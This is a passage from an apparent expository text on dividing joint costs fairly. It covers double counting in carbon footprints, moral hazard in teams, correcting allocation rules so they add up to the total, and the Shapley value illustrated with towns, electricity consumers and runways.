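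The standard allows the emissions that different companies report to overlap. A company's Scope 1 emissions come from sources it owns or controls, its Scope 2 emissions from producing the energy it buys, and its Scope 3 emissions from the rest of its supply chain and from the use of its products. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Myth busting* explains that no two companies are supposed to report the same emissions as Scope 1, or the same emissions as Scope 2, but many may report the same Scope 3 emissions. For example, a steel mill's emissions can appear in the Scope 3 figures of a carmaker, a parts supplier and a car rental firm. Each figure can be useful to the company that reports it, but their sum is a poor measure of how much gas reached the atmosphere.

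*Double counting in supply chain carbon footprinting* (Caro, Corbett and colleagues, 2013) shows that footprints can need to overlap even when firms pay for the emissions assigned to them. It models a supply chain as a set of processes, each of which any combination of firms can influence. In one version, a planner assigns emissions to firms and taxes each firm in proportion to its assigned amount. In another, a leading company offsets all the emissions in the chain and recovers some of the cost from the other firms. In both versions, the firms make the best effort to cut emissions only if the assigned amounts add up to more than the actual emissions. This remains true when the tax per tonne equals the full social cost of a tonne.

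Suppose that a tonne of emissions does 50 dollars of damage and is taxed at that amount, and that a manufacturer and a retailer can each eliminate one tonne of their joint emissions for 30 dollars. If the planner assigns half of every tonne to each firm, a firm that eliminates a tonne saves only 25 dollars in tax. Neither firm will spend 30 dollars to save 25, so they emit both tonnes, even though eliminating each would bring a net gain of 20 dollars. If the planner instead assigns every tonne in full to both firms, each firm saves 50 dollars by eliminating a tonne, so both firms do so.

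The drawback of this solution is that the planner collects 100 dollars on every remaining tonne, twice the damage that tonne does. A fixed refund that doesn't depend on emissions could return the excess without weakening the incentive. In an earlier version of the work, *Carbon-Optimal and Carbon-Neutral Supply Chains* (2011), Caro and colleagues called the usual concern with avoiding double counting "misguided" when the purpose is to set incentives.

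*Incentives and Emission Responsibility Allocation in Supply Chains* instead requires the assigned emissions to add up to the true footprint. It shows that, among all schemes that meet this requirement, the Shapley value has the smallest worst-case deviation from the socially best level of pollution when firms' costs of cutting emissions are private information. This is a good reason to use the Shapley value if the total must be exact. But the comparison leaves out schemes that count emissions more than once, so it isn't an argument against Caro and colleagues.

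### When the division changes the total

The taxed firms in the carbon example make payments, so their shares don't really serve as measures. Requiring the shares to add up to the exact total causes trouble there because the shares affect how much the firms emit. Cost allocation usually starts from a fixed total cost c(N), and it is easy to forget that the users may be able to change it.

Taxes provide a simple case in which the way a company divides its costs changes the total left to divide. Shubik describes a multinational oil company with branches in dozens of countries, which has to consider its total tax bill when it allocates costs and revenues. He writes that at one time even the most incompetent manager in Venezuela could hardly fail to report enormous profits, while a competent one in Great Britain was expected to report losses. Suppose a company moves 1 million dollars of shared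 cost from a branch that pays 10% tax to one that pays 40%. If both branches are profitable and the authorities accept the change, the company saves 300,000 dollars in tax.

A more general problem arises when users can take trouble that nobody else observes. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied it for workers who share what they produce. Take two workers who choose efforts a₁ and a₂. Their output is a₁ + a₂, and effort a costs a worker a²/2, so each additional bit of effort is harder than the last. Everybody can see the output, but nobody can see who worked how hard, so pay can depend only on output. The surplus is output minus the cost of effort:

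a₁ + a₂ − a₁²/2 − a₂²/2

One more unit of effort always adds 1 to output, and at effort a it costs a. The surplus is therefore greatest when both efforts equal 1. Output is then 2, the two efforts cost 0.5 each, and the surplus is 1.

If the workers split the output equally, the first worker receives (a₁ + a₂)/2 and bears a cost of a₁²/2. This worker gets only half of what additional effort produces, and so stops at a₁ = 1/2. The second worker does the same. Output falls to 1, the efforts cost 0.125 each, and the surplus is 0.75. Unequal percentages reduce the surplus further, as the table shows.

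| Pay scheme | Effort of worker 1 | Effort of worker 2 | Output | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Three quarters to worker 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Everything to worker 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 each if output reaches 2, otherwise nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Holmström proved that no scheme that always pays out exactly the output can do as well as the last row. Border's lecture notes on the theorem, *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), give the central idea. Suppose both workers are making the best effort, and one of them cuts it from 1 to 0.9. This saves the worker 0.095 in effort and lowers output by 0.1. To deter it, the scheme must cut that worker's pay by at least 0.095. But nobody knows which worker slackened, so the scheme has to cut both workers' pay, by at least 0.19 in total. If the payments always equal the output, they can fall by only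 0.1.

The last scheme in the table avoids the problem by letting the shares add up to less than the output. If output reaches 2, each worker receives 0.9 for effort that cost 0.5, and the remaining 0.2 goes to neither. If output falls short, neither worker gets anything, so neither wants to cause the shortfall. Border uses a scheme of this form to show that a team can achieve the best effort if it may throw money away.

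The scheme has its own weaknesses. Both workers doing nothing is also a stable outcome, because if one does nothing, the other would have to bear an effort cost of 2 to earn 0.9. An outsider who keeps the output when the team misses its target gains from failure and could afford to bribe a worker to slacken, but if the workers keep it, the threat of losing it is not credible.

Other conditions can remove the conflict. Rasmusen (1987) found that when workers dislike risk, some contracts that pay out exactly the output can bring about the best effort. *Joint Production in Teams* considers output with several measurable dimensions, such as quantity, quality and delivery time. In that setting, an exact division can almost always achieve the best result if the number of output dimensions is greater than the total number of effort dimensions divided by one less than the number of workers. Two workers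 with one dimension of effort each would need at least three dimensions of output, because the number must be greater than 2/1. Three such workers would need only two, because the number must be greater than 3/2.

Holmström's result also applies to shared bills. Suppose that towns A and B can each lower a joint water bill by finding leaks, that nobody can observe how hard they look, and that the costs and benefits are the same as for the two workers, but in millions of dollars. If the towns split the bill equally, each looks half as hard as it should, and together they lose $0.25 million. They could avoid this loss if each town paid the full amount of any change in the bill, minus a fixed deduction set so that total payments equal the bill when both look as hard as they should. If the bill then came in $0.1 million higher, the towns would together pay $0.2 million more. This is the same double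 counting that Caro and colleagues recommend for carbon.

Such a scheme collects the right total when everything goes as planned, but an efficient rule has to do so in every case. The conflict therefore matters only where users have some hidden influence on the cost. If meters can show which town has the leaks, each town can pay for its own. Shubik thinks cooperative game theory is best suited to problems such as telephone systems, shared computers and aircraft loading, where users often decide little more than whether to use the service. He expects incentive problems to be common in a company's internal accounts, and thinks many of them need a more detailed model. One example is Lemaire's insurance manager, who had policies printed outside the company because of an allocation formula.

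Users can also change the total by misstating what a service is worth to them, a problem for the theory of strategyproof procedures.

### Whether every division is arbitrary

Even if all four premises hold, one might object that there is no right way to divide a joint cost, so requiring the shares to add up only forces accountants to invent numbers. According to Young and colleagues, Ransmeier, writing about the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1942, and Thomas, writing in 1974, both concluded that no allocation of joint costs is economically justifiable. Young and colleagues answer that somebody usually has to allocate a project's costs anyway. Shubik similarly argues that economists who ask why anyone should bother have a valid criticism only if they can point to a workable alternative that serves the purpose better.

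These replies show that a division may be unavoidable, but not that any particular division is justified. Still, less is arbitrary than the objection implies. If each town pays at least its marginal cost and no more than its stand-alone cost, A's share must lie between 5.3 and 6.5 million dollars, B's between 2.6 and 4.2 million, and C's between 0.3 and 1.5 million. The dispute is therefore over the 2.4 million that marginal costs leave uncovered. Ransmeier himself accepted part of this reasoning. According to Young and colleagues, he stated that no participant should pay more than its alternative cost, and he applied this principle to groups as well as individuals.

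Dropping the requirement that shares equal the total cost wouldn't make the division less arbitrary. If the towns paid only their marginal costs, somebody would have to decide which taxpayers should cover the 2.4 million dollars. That decision would also divide a joint cost, but among more people, most of whom never use the water.

The objection is much stronger against using the shares to make decisions. Suppose the water is worth 0.5 million dollars to C, and an allocation rule assigns C a share of 1 million. Serving C adds only 0.3 million to the cost, so including it yields a net gain of 0.2 million. An accountant who compared C's share with the value of the water would wrongly conclude that the project should leave C out. The decision should use C's marginal cost instead. The towns can still divide the bill exactly. If C pays 0.4 million, A and B pay 10.2 million between them, which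 is less than the 10.3 million they would pay without C.

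## Charges that miss the total, and ways to close the gap

Marginal costs are the right figures for deciding whom to serve, but charging them usually raises the wrong total. For the three towns, marginal-cost charges raise $8.2 million of the $10.6 million needed, while stand-alone charges raise $12.2 million. When costs are submodular, marginal-cost charges never raise more than the total cost, and stand-alone charges never raise less.

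To see why, let the users join one at a time, in any order, and record what each adds to the cost. In the order A, B, C, the towns add 6.5, 3.8 and 0.3 million, which makes 10.6 million. The additions always come to the total cost, because everything else cancels. If we number the users from 1 to n in the order they join,

c(N) = c({1}) + [c({1, 2}) − c({1})] + … + [c(N) − c({1, …, n − 1})]

Submodularity means that a user adds the most when it joins first and the least when it joins last. Each term therefore lies between that user's marginal cost and its stand-alone cost, and adding up the terms gives

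sum of marginal costs ≤ c(N) ≤ sum of stand-alone costs

The same argument shows that, with submodular costs, marginal charges fall short of the total whenever there is a saving to share. If they covered the total exactly, every user would add exactly its marginal cost in every order. Each user comes first in some order, so its stand-alone cost would equal its marginal cost, and cooperation would save nothing.

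Without submodularity, marginal charges can add up to more or less than the total cost. For the three taxi passengers, they add up to 3, while the taxis cost 2. They can also equal the total cost exactly even though cooperation saves money, as they did in most of the hours covered by a Danish electricity study.

### A year of electricity imbalances

In *Sharing the Gains of Aggregation*, Eriksen and Kazempour study 19 Danish consumers who buy power from the same solar plant through an intermediary. The intermediary forecasts what each consumer will need and trades the difference in advance. The forecasts are never quite right, so in every hour some consumers have too little power and others have too much. Eriksen and Kazempour use real consumption, prices and solar output for the 8,784 hours of 2024 to calculate what these imbalances would have cost any group of the consumers.

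An imbalance costs money only if it worsens the whole grid's imbalance. When the grid is short of power, a group pays a penalty for using more than it scheduled, but not for using less. Pooling saves money because one consumer's deficit can cancel another's surplus. The 19 consumers' pooled imbalances cost €179,981, about 10% less than they would have cost separately.

Marginal charges would have left €10,995 of this unpaid, or about 6%, and the intermediary would have had to bear the loss. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, which economists value because it encourages truthful reporting, would have left a much larger shortfall. It charges each consumer for the harm its presence does to the others. In this setting a consumer's presence never harms the others on balance, so nobody pays and some consumers receive money. The intermediary would have paid out €10,995 on top of the whole imbalance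 cost, a loss of €190,976. Encouraging truthful reporting would have brought it little benefit, since it makes all the forecasts itself and the consumers have nothing to misreport.

The simplest way to collect exactly the total cost is a flat rate, which divides the cost in proportion to consumption. It would have charged some consumers more than twice their stand-alone cost. One consumer uses more power than the other 18 combined, and most of the others would have subsidized it. Under the flat rate, some group of consumers could have saved €32,486 by leaving. The efficient rules that use the cost function gave fairly similar bills, so replacing the flat rate mattered much more than which of these rules replaced it.

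### When marginal charges cover the cost

Two hypothetical one-hour examples show how the Danish shortfall arises. Suppose three consumers pool their imbalances, the grid is short of power, and each megawatt-hour of deficit costs €10.

| | Imbalance, hour 1 | Marginal charge | Imbalance, hour 2 | Marginal charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer 1 | 4 short | €40 | 4 short | €10 |
| Consumer 2 | 3 short | €30 | 1 over | −€10 |
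| Consumer 3 | 2 over | −€20 | 2 over | −€20 |
| All three | 5 short, costing €50 | €50 | 1 short, costing €10 | −€20 |

In the first hour, the group would still be short if any one consumer left. Each departure therefore changes the bill by €10 for every megawatt-hour of that consumer's imbalance, and these changes add up to the whole bill. The consumers would pay €70 in total if they were billed separately, so pooling saves €20, all of which goes to consumer 3.

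In the second hour, if consumer 1 left, the others would have a surplus, which costs nothing. The group would save only the €10 it now pays, although consumer 1's deficit would cost €40 by itself. The other two still get full credit for reducing that deficit, so the group pays its members €20 more than it collects from them, and it also owes the market €10.

Eriksen and Kazempour prove that, in their setting, marginal charges exactly cover an hour's cost when no single member's departure would change the price that applies to the group's imbalance. Otherwise they fall short. A departure changes that price only if it turns a deficit into a surplus or the reverse. In 2024 the charges covered the cost exactly in 6,733 hours, and the entire €10,995 shortfall came from the other 2,051. The largest consumer's departure would have reversed the group's imbalance in 1,372 hours, while the departure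 of one of the others would have done so in only two.

### Splitting the gap equally or in proportion

A rule that misses the total can still be a useful starting point. Suppose a rule f charges user i the amount fᵢ, and its charges add up to F. There are two simple ways to make them add up to c(N):

- Equal correction: user i pays fᵢ + (c(N) − F)/n.
- Proportional correction: user i pays fᵢ × c(N)/F.

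If each town pays its marginal cost, the charges fall 2.4 million dollars short of the total. An equal correction adds 0.8 million to each charge, so A pays 6.1 million, B 3.4 million and C 1.1 million. Tijs and Driessen call this the equal charge method and list it among those that the Tennessee Valley Authority considered in the 1930s. A proportional correction raises every charge by about 29%, to 6.85, 3.36 and 0.39 million. A would then pay more than the 6.5 million its own works would cost.

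The corrections can also remove an excess. The Banzhaf value, which charges each user the plain average of the cost it adds to each group of the other users, gives 6.1, 3.6 and 1.1 million. These charges add up to 10.8 million, 0.2 million too much. An equal correction reduces each charge by about 67,000 dollars, to 6.03, 3.53 and 1.03 million. A proportional correction reduces each by just under 2%, to 5.99, 3.53 and 1.08 million. B pays the same either way because its original charge is a third of the 10.8 million.

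The equally corrected charges are also the towns' Shapley values. This is always true with three users, because the Shapley and Banzhaf values then differ by the same amount for each user, but it is not true in general with four. If village D joins, the Banzhaf charges become 6.1, 3.6, 1.1 and 0, and an equal correction takes 50,000 dollars off each. D would therefore be paid 50,000 dollars, although its Shapley value is zero.

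An equal correction can also charge a null user. If charges start at marginal cost, each of the four users would pay 600,000 dollars of the gap, including D, even though the waterworks costs the same with or without D. A proportional correction avoids this because it leaves a zero charge at zero.

A proportional correction can work badly when some charges are negative. In Tijs and Driessen's supply network, the marginal costs are −10, 30 and 30, and the total cost is 100. Doubling the charges makes them add up, but the first consumer would receive 20 and the others would pay 60 each, which is what they would pay alone. Adding the same amount to each charge instead gives about 6.7, 46.7 and 46.7. In the second Danish-style hour, where the charges add up to −€20 and the cost is €10, a proportional correction would multiply every charge by −0.5, and the only consumer to receive money would be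 consumer 1, whose deficit causes the whole cost.

Another reason to correct the Banzhaf value equally is that it keeps the total charges of smaller groups as close as possible, overall, to those groups' own costs. If we measure closeness by the sum of the squared differences, the best charges that add up to 10.6 million are again 6.03, 3.53 and 1.03 million. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) treats this as fitting a simple cost function, in which every user has a fixed price, to the real one. *Individual weighted excess and least square values* traces the equal correction to Hammer and Holzman, and the proportional one to Dubey and Shapley.

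The best fit may still charge a user more than its stand-alone cost. Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and Fiestras-Janeiro show that a truncated version of the equal correction gives the least square nucleolus, which is the best fit among divisions that charge no user more than its stand-alone cost.

### Blending marginal and stand-alone charges

Marginal costs raise too little from the towns and stand-alone costs raise too much, so some mixture of the two must raise the right amount. If each user pays a fraction θ of its stand-alone cost and 1 − θ of its marginal cost, the charges add up to c(N) when

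θ = (c(N) − sum of marginal costs) / (sum of stand-alone costs − sum of marginal costs)

For the towns, θ = (10.6 − 8.2)/(12.2 − 8.2) = 2.4/4.0 = 0.6. Each town therefore pays 60% of its stand-alone cost and 40% of its marginal cost:

- A pays 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 5.3 = 6.02 million.
- B pays 0.6 × 4.2 + 0.4 × 2.6 = 3.56 million.
- C pays 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 1.02 million.

These add up to 10.6 million. Village D would pay nothing, since both of its costs are zero. In the Danish study the weight on stand-alone costs would be roughly 35%.

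Water engineers reach the same charges by a different route, the separable costs-remaining benefits method. According to Young and colleagues, planners use it for multipurpose reservoirs in the United States and other countries. It works in three steps:

1. Charge each user its marginal cost.
2. Find the most that each user would be willing to pay, which is its stand-alone cost or its benefit from the project, whichever is smaller. Subtract its marginal cost to get its "remaining benefit".
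3. Divide the unpaid cost in proportion to the remaining benefits.

If each town values the water at no less than its stand-alone cost, the remaining benefits are 1.2 million for A, 1.6 million for B and 1.2 million for C, or 4.0 million in all. The unpaid 2.4 million is 60% of this, so each town pays the blend of its marginal and stand-alone costs, which is its marginal cost plus 60% of the difference between the two.

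The two methods differ when a benefit is smaller than a stand-alone cost. Suppose the water is worth only 0.9 million to C. The blend charges C 1.02 million, so C would refuse to take part. The engineers' method reduces C's remaining benefit to 0.6 million and its charge to about 0.72 million, while A pays 6.15 million and B pays 3.73 million. C then has a reason to join, but the planner needs to know what the water is worth to C, which is much harder to find out than the cost of a pipeline.

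Young and colleagues complain that the method brings in marginal costs ad hoc, and so loses the simple idea of charging users in proportion to their benefits. The Gately point, proposed in 1974 for sharing the gains from regional cooperation in electric power planning, gives a better reason for using marginal costs. It starts from what would happen if a user left. Suppose A pays 6.02 million and B and C together pay 4.58 million. If A left, B and C would have to pay 5.3 million for their own plant, which is 0.72 million more. A would pay 6.5 million alone, which is 0.48 million more. The others' loss divided by A's loss, 1.5, is A's "propensity to disrupt". When a user's ratio is high, its leaving would hurt the others much more than it would hurt the user itself.

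If the charges xᵢ add up to c(N), and Mᵢ is user i's marginal cost, the ratio is

dᵢ = (xᵢ − Mᵢ) / (c(i) − xᵢ)

The Gately point is the division that makes the largest of these ratios as small as possible. When the blend exists, with each marginal cost below the stand-alone cost, this happens when every user has the same ratio d. Solving for the charge gives

xᵢ = (Mᵢ + d × c(i)) / (1 + d)

For the towns, d is 1.5, which again puts a weight of 0.6 on stand-alone costs. The Gately point, the blend and the engineers' method therefore all give the same charges, as long as no town's benefit is smaller than its stand-alone cost.

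This rule is also easy to compute, because it requires only the costs of each user alone, of everyone together, and of everyone except one. For the 19 Danish consumers that is 39 figures, compared with more than half a million for the Shapley value. But the rule doesn't take into account the costs of middle-sized groups, so one of them might do better alone.

### What the corrections have in common

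*Construction of Compromise Values for Cooperative Games* (Gilles and van den Brink, 2025) puts all three corrections into one framework. Each user has a lower and an upper figure, and every user's charge moves the same fraction of the way from the lower to the upper, until the charges add up to the total. For the blend, the lower figure is the marginal cost and the upper is the stand-alone cost. For scaling down the towns' stand-alone charges, the figures are zero and the stand-alone cost, and the fraction is 87%. For an equal correction of marginal charges, they are the marginal cost and the marginal cost plus the whole gap. A's figures are then 5.3 and 7.7 million, and its charge is a third of the way between them, at 6.1 million.

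Gilles and van den Brink prove that, once the lower and upper figures are fixed, efficiency and two other conditions determine the rule. The first condition is that giving everyone the lower figure and then dividing the rest must lead to the same shares as dividing everything at once. The second is that if all the lower figures are zero, the shares must be proportional to the upper ones. So the disagreement is about which figures to use, and Gilles and van den Brink think the answer depends on the application.

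The method works only if the total lies between the sums of the lower and upper figures. It fails for the taxi passengers, who each have a stand-alone cost of 1 and a marginal cost of 1. Any blend of the two gives charges that add up to 3, but the taxis cost 2. Staudacher and Anwander (2019), in *Conditions for the uniqueness of the Gately point for cooperative games*, identify this kind of failure, in which the common ratio d is −1 and the formula for the charges divides by zero.

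We can avoid the problem by using the least and the most that a user could add to any group's cost. For a taxi passenger these are 0 and 1, so a charge two thirds of the way between them is 2/3. Gilles and van den Brink prove that such a rule exists for every game, by adding up what users contribute as they join one at a time. For submodular costs, the least a user can add is its marginal cost and the most is its stand-alone cost, so the rule gives the same charges as the blend.

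### Scaling costs or scaling savings

A proportional correction can be applied to either the charges or the savings, and the resulting bills differ. Under the Banzhaf charges of 6.1, 3.6 and 1.1 million, the towns save 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 million compared with building alone. These savings add up to 1.4 million, while the joint works save 1.6 million. Scaling the savings up by a seventh is just as natural as scaling the charges down, but A would then pay 6.04 million instead of 5.99 million, about 56,000 dollars more.

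The difference is much larger for marginal charges, which give the towns savings of 1.2, 1.6 and 1.2 million. Scaling these down so that they total 1.6 million instead of 4.0 million produces savings of 0.48, 0.64 and 0.48 million, and subtracting those from the stand-alone costs gives the same charges as the blend. So A pays 6.02 million if the planner scales savings and 6.85 million if the planner scales costs. The table shows the charges for A, B and C, in millions of dollars.

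| Starting charges | Equal correction | Costs scaled | Savings scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal: 5.3, 2.6, 0.3 | 6.10, 3.40, 1.10 | 6.85, 3.36, 0.39 | 6.02, 3.56, 1.02 |
| Banzhaf: 6.1, 3.6, 1.1 | 6.03, 3.53, 1.03 | 5.99, 3.53, 1.08 | 6.04, 3.51, 1.04 |
| Stand-alone: 6.5, 4.2, 1.5 | 5.97, 3.67, 0.97 | 5.65, 3.65, 1.30 | Impossible, as all savings are zero |

An equal correction gives the same bills whether it is applied to charges or savings, because adding 0.8 million to a charge takes 0.8 million off the matching saving.

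Scaling the charges has a practical weakness because the result depends on which costs the accountants include. Suppose C needs local pipes that cost 1 million dollars under every plan. If the planner adds them to the joint account, no actual cost changes, but C's Banzhaf charge rises to 2.1 million, and the charges add up to 11.8 million for a total cost of 11.6 million. After scaling, C pays about 2.064 million. Subtracting the pipes leaves 1.064 million for the shared works, about 15,000 dollars less than before, and A and B make up the difference.

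Young and colleagues think a method should not depend on such choices. Scaling savings meets this condition because the pipes raise C's costs by the same amount whether or not it cooperates, so they cancel out of the saving. Where the starting charges leave positive savings to scale, savings seem the better basis for a proportional correction.

### Axioms for correcting any rule

So far the choice between an equal and a proportional correction has rested on examples. Funaki, Koriyama and Nakada (2026), in *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles*, look for general principles. They point out that people may not agree on which rule to correct, so they study procedures that can correct any rule. An "efficient extension operator" is a procedure that takes a rule f and returns an efficient one. They impose two conditions on it:

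- Equal treatment: if the original rule always charges two users the same amount, the corrected rule does too.
- Equality for equal surplus: if two original rules have the same total in some case and charge a user the same amount, that user pays the same after either rule is corrected. How the rules divide the rest among the others doesn't matter.

A third condition, which has two versions, compares different cases under the same original rule. The equal-gap version requires a user's corrected charge to be the same in any two cases where its original charge and the gap c(N) − F are the same. The equal-ratio version uses the ratio c(N)/F instead of the gap. Funaki and colleagues prove that only the equal correction satisfies the first two conditions and the equal-gap version. With the equal-ratio version, only the proportional correction satisfies all three conditions, provided that the original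 charges have a positive total.

Town C, whose Banzhaf charge is 1.1 million when the gap is −0.2 million, illustrates the proof. Equality for equal surplus and the equal-gap condition together imply that C's corrected charge depends only on these two numbers. A simpler case with the same two numbers is a rule that charges everybody 1.1 million whatever the cost, applied to three users whose total cost is 3.1 million. It collects 3.3 million, so the gap is again −0.2 million. Equal treatment requires the three to pay the same after the correction, and efficiency then sets each charge at 3.1/3, or about 1.03 million. C must therefore pay this too, which is what the equal correction gives.

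To meet the equal-ratio condition, the total cost in the easier case must be 3.3 × 10.6/10.8, or about 3.24 million. C's charge under the proportional correction is a third of that, or 1.08 million.

The theorem narrows the options but doesn't establish which of the two corrections is better. Anyone who doubts that equal gaps should lead to equal charges has the same reason to doubt the equal correction. The conditions also exclude some reasonable alternatives. A half-and-half mixture of the two corrections satisfies equal treatment and equality for equal surplus, but fails both the equal-gap and the equal-ratio conditions. Blending a rule's charges with stand-alone costs fails too, because a user's corrected charge then depends on the cost of serving that user alone. Planners often want to use that information when allocating costs.

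A stronger argument for the equal correction is that, in networks, it preserves Myerson's fairness condition on new links. Suppose again that the towns can build the 10.6 million works whatever links they have, and that the Myerson value sets their charges before correction. With no links, those charges are their stand-alone costs. A link between A and B lowers both towns' uncorrected charges by 0.2 million. An equal correction still leaves both bills lower by the same amount, about 67,000 dollars. With a proportional correction, the link lowers B's bill by about 56,000 dollars but raises A's by about 12,000.

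Funaki and colleagues prove that, under two further conditions, only the equal correction preserves Myerson's fairness wherever the original rule satisfies it. One of those conditions requires the average correction per user to be the same in every connected part of the network, which assumes much of the conclusion. The example doesn't depend on that assumption. A correction is hard to defend if it makes A pay more because A formed a link that reduced its original charge.

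## How the Shapley value distributes exactly the total

The Shapley value needs no correction, because its charges always add up to c(N). It charges each user the average of what that user adds to the cost, over all the orders in which the users could join. As a formula,

φᵢ(c) = sum over all groups S containing i of [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! / n!] × [c(S) − c(S without i)]

In this formula, s is the number of users in S, and n!, or n × (n − 1) × … × 1, is the number of possible orders. The second bracket is the cost user i adds when it completes the group S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which i completes S, since the other members of S can be arranged before i in (s − 1)! ways and everyone else can be arranged after it in (n − s)! ways.

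Three towns can join in six orders, and Young and colleagues work through all of them. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6.5 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 10.6 |
| A, C, B | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 10.6 |
| B, A, C | 6.1 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 10.6 |
| B, C, A | 5.3 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 10.6 |
| C, A, B | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 10.6 |
| C, B, A | 5.3 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 10.6 |
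| Average | 6.033 | 3.533 | 1.033 | 10.6 |

### Why every average over orders adds up

Each row comes to 10.6 million because, as before, the intermediate costs cancel. Mathematicians call this telescoping, and *Privilege Scores* (2025) uses it to prove efficiency in general. We can sum everybody's Shapley values by totaling the costs that users add in each order, then averaging those totals over all the orders. Each total is c(N), so the average is c(N) too.

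The proof doesn't require the costs to have any particular structure, such as submodularity. The taxi passengers' costs are not submodular, but in every order the first passenger adds 1, the second 0 and the third 1, so each pays 2/3 and the shares add up to the total cost of 2. The six Swedish clusters, whose costs aren't submodular either, can join in 720 orders. Their Shapley values range from 6.61 to 20.01 million kronor and add up to the joint cost of 83.82 million.

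The shares would add up to the total even if the orders had unequal weights. A rule that always used the order A, B, C would charge 6.5, 3.8 and 0.3 million, which is just as efficient, although C would get three quarters of the saving merely for coming last. The Shapley value weights the orders equally to ensure equal treatment. Efficiency only requires the weights to belong to whole orders. The Banzhaf value instead gives equal weight to the four groups that a town could join, including the empty one, so each town comes first with a weight of one quarter. Some town comes first in every order, so in any mixture of orders the three towns' weights for coming first must add up to one. Under the Banzhaf value they add up to three quarters, so no mixture of orders can produce them.

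For the telescoping sum to equal the total cost, serving nobody must also cost nothing. Suppose the towns owe 0.2 million dollars for a completed survey, even if none of them builds anything. No town adds this cost by joining, so the Shapley value leaves it out. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, keep such an amount as a separate, undistributed item. To recover it from the towns, a planner could include it in the cost of every group with at least one member. The first town to join would then add the 0.2 million, and each town is first in a third of the orders, so each would pay a third of it.

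### Estimates from a sample of orders

The 19 Danish electricity consumers could join in about 120 quadrillion orders. With a large group, a planner can instead draw some orders at random and average what each consumer adds to the cost in them. Each order of 19 consumers requires only 19 cost figures. *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling* (2019) traces this sampling method to a paper from 2009.

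The shares in each order add up to the total cost, so their average does too, however few orders the planner draws. The orders A, B, C and C, B, A alone give shares of 5.9, 3.8 and 0.9 million dollars. B's share is about 0.27 million too high and the other two are each about 0.13 million too low, but the three still add up to 10.6 million. *New allocation rule based on graph structures and their application to economic phenomena* (2025), which applies the Shapley value to supply chains, makes the same point about its own estimates. It notes that the errors shrink with the square root of the number of orders, so halving them takes four times as many orders. In preliminary tests on networks of up to 15 members, estimates from 30,000 orders ranked the members almost exactly as the full calculation did.

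Drawing an order together with its reverse can also give the exact Shapley values from just those two orders. Mayer and Wüthrich, who study the use of Shapley values to divide a statistical model's prediction among its inputs, prove that this happens if no interaction involves more than two users. Whatever A and B save as a pair goes to the one that joins later. In the reverse order it goes to the other, so on average each gets half, which is its Shapley share. For the towns, the two orders do not give the exact answer because 0.8 million of the 1.6 million saving requires all three. The last to join gets this part, and B is not last in either order. If the joint works cost 11.4 million, only the savings between pairs would remain, and the same two orders would give the exact Shapley values of 6.3, 3.8 and 1.3 million.

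If a planner samples orders separately for each user, the estimated shares may not add up to the total cost. Suppose the planner estimates A's share from the orders A, B, C and C, B, A, B's from A, B, C and B, A, C, and C's from A, C, B and B, C, A. The estimates are 5.9, 4.0 and 1.3 million, which together exceed the total cost by 0.6 million. Each estimate is right on average over many samples, but the shares from this sample have to add up to the actual cost, so the planner would still need an equal or proportional correction. Bei and colleagues estimate each claimant's Shapley value separately, to within a chosen percentage and with high probability. A mismatch with the total doesn't matter in their problem because they use the values as a benchmark and don't pay them out. For the towns, if every share were off by 5% in the same direction, the total would be off by 0.53 million.

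Sampling groups instead of orders can also preserve the total if the adjustments cancel. In *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026), each user starts with an equal share of the total. Sampling a group then raises its members' shares and lowers the outsiders' shares by the same amount overall. With three towns, sampling A alone adds a third of A's cost to A's share and subtracts a sixth of it from B's and C's shares each. Sampling a pair adds a sixth of the pair's cost to each member's share and subtracts a third from the outsider's. If the planner samples only some of the six groups smaller than N, the planner scales up all the adjustments to compensate.

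Shares can add up to the exact total and still be inaccurate. If the sample consists of A alone, B alone, and A and B together, the method charges A 9.9 million and B 7.6 million, and pays C 6.9 million. These absurd shares still add up to the total of 10.6 million. Applying the method to savings works much better on the same sample, with charges of 5.83, 3.53 and 1.23 million, because the large stand-alone costs no longer enter the adjustments.

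Another approach imposes the total from the start. Mayer and Wüthrich describe the Shapley values as the per-user prices that best fit the groups' costs, among those that add up to c(N). The fit minimizes squared errors, weighted by group size. With three users, all the weights are equal, so the best unweighted fit, which the Banzhaf charges gave after equal corrections, also gave the towns' Shapley values. With four users, a pair counts half as much as a single user or a group of three, so the two rules can give different charges.

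### Splitting a runway by segments

The Shapley value for airport runways can be calculated without sampling because runway costs have a simple structure. *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* shows that a rule already proposed for landing charges gives exactly the Shapley value. Dobzinski and Ovadia set out the steps in *Combinatorial Cost Sharing*. All users split the cost of the runway that the smallest plane needs, all but the smallest split the extra cost of the runway that the second-smallest needs, and so on up to the largest.

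Suppose three airlines need runways costing 3, 5 and 9.

| Segment | Cost | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 4 | – | – | 4 |
| All | 9 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

In any joining order, the first airline that needs a segment adds the segment's whole cost, and later ones add nothing. If k airlines need the segment, each is first among them equally often, so on average each pays 1/k of the cost. The users of each segment therefore cover its cost exactly, and the charges add up to the cost of the whole runway. Charging marginal costs would have raised only 4, the cost of the last segment, and stand-alone charges would have raised 17.

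The rule needs only one cost figure per airline, whereas a general cost function has one for each group of airlines. In Thomson's example, four airlines need runways costing 2, 3, 6 and 7. They pay about 0.50, 0.83, 2.33 and 3.33, which add up to 7 before rounding.

### Any cost function as a list of facilities

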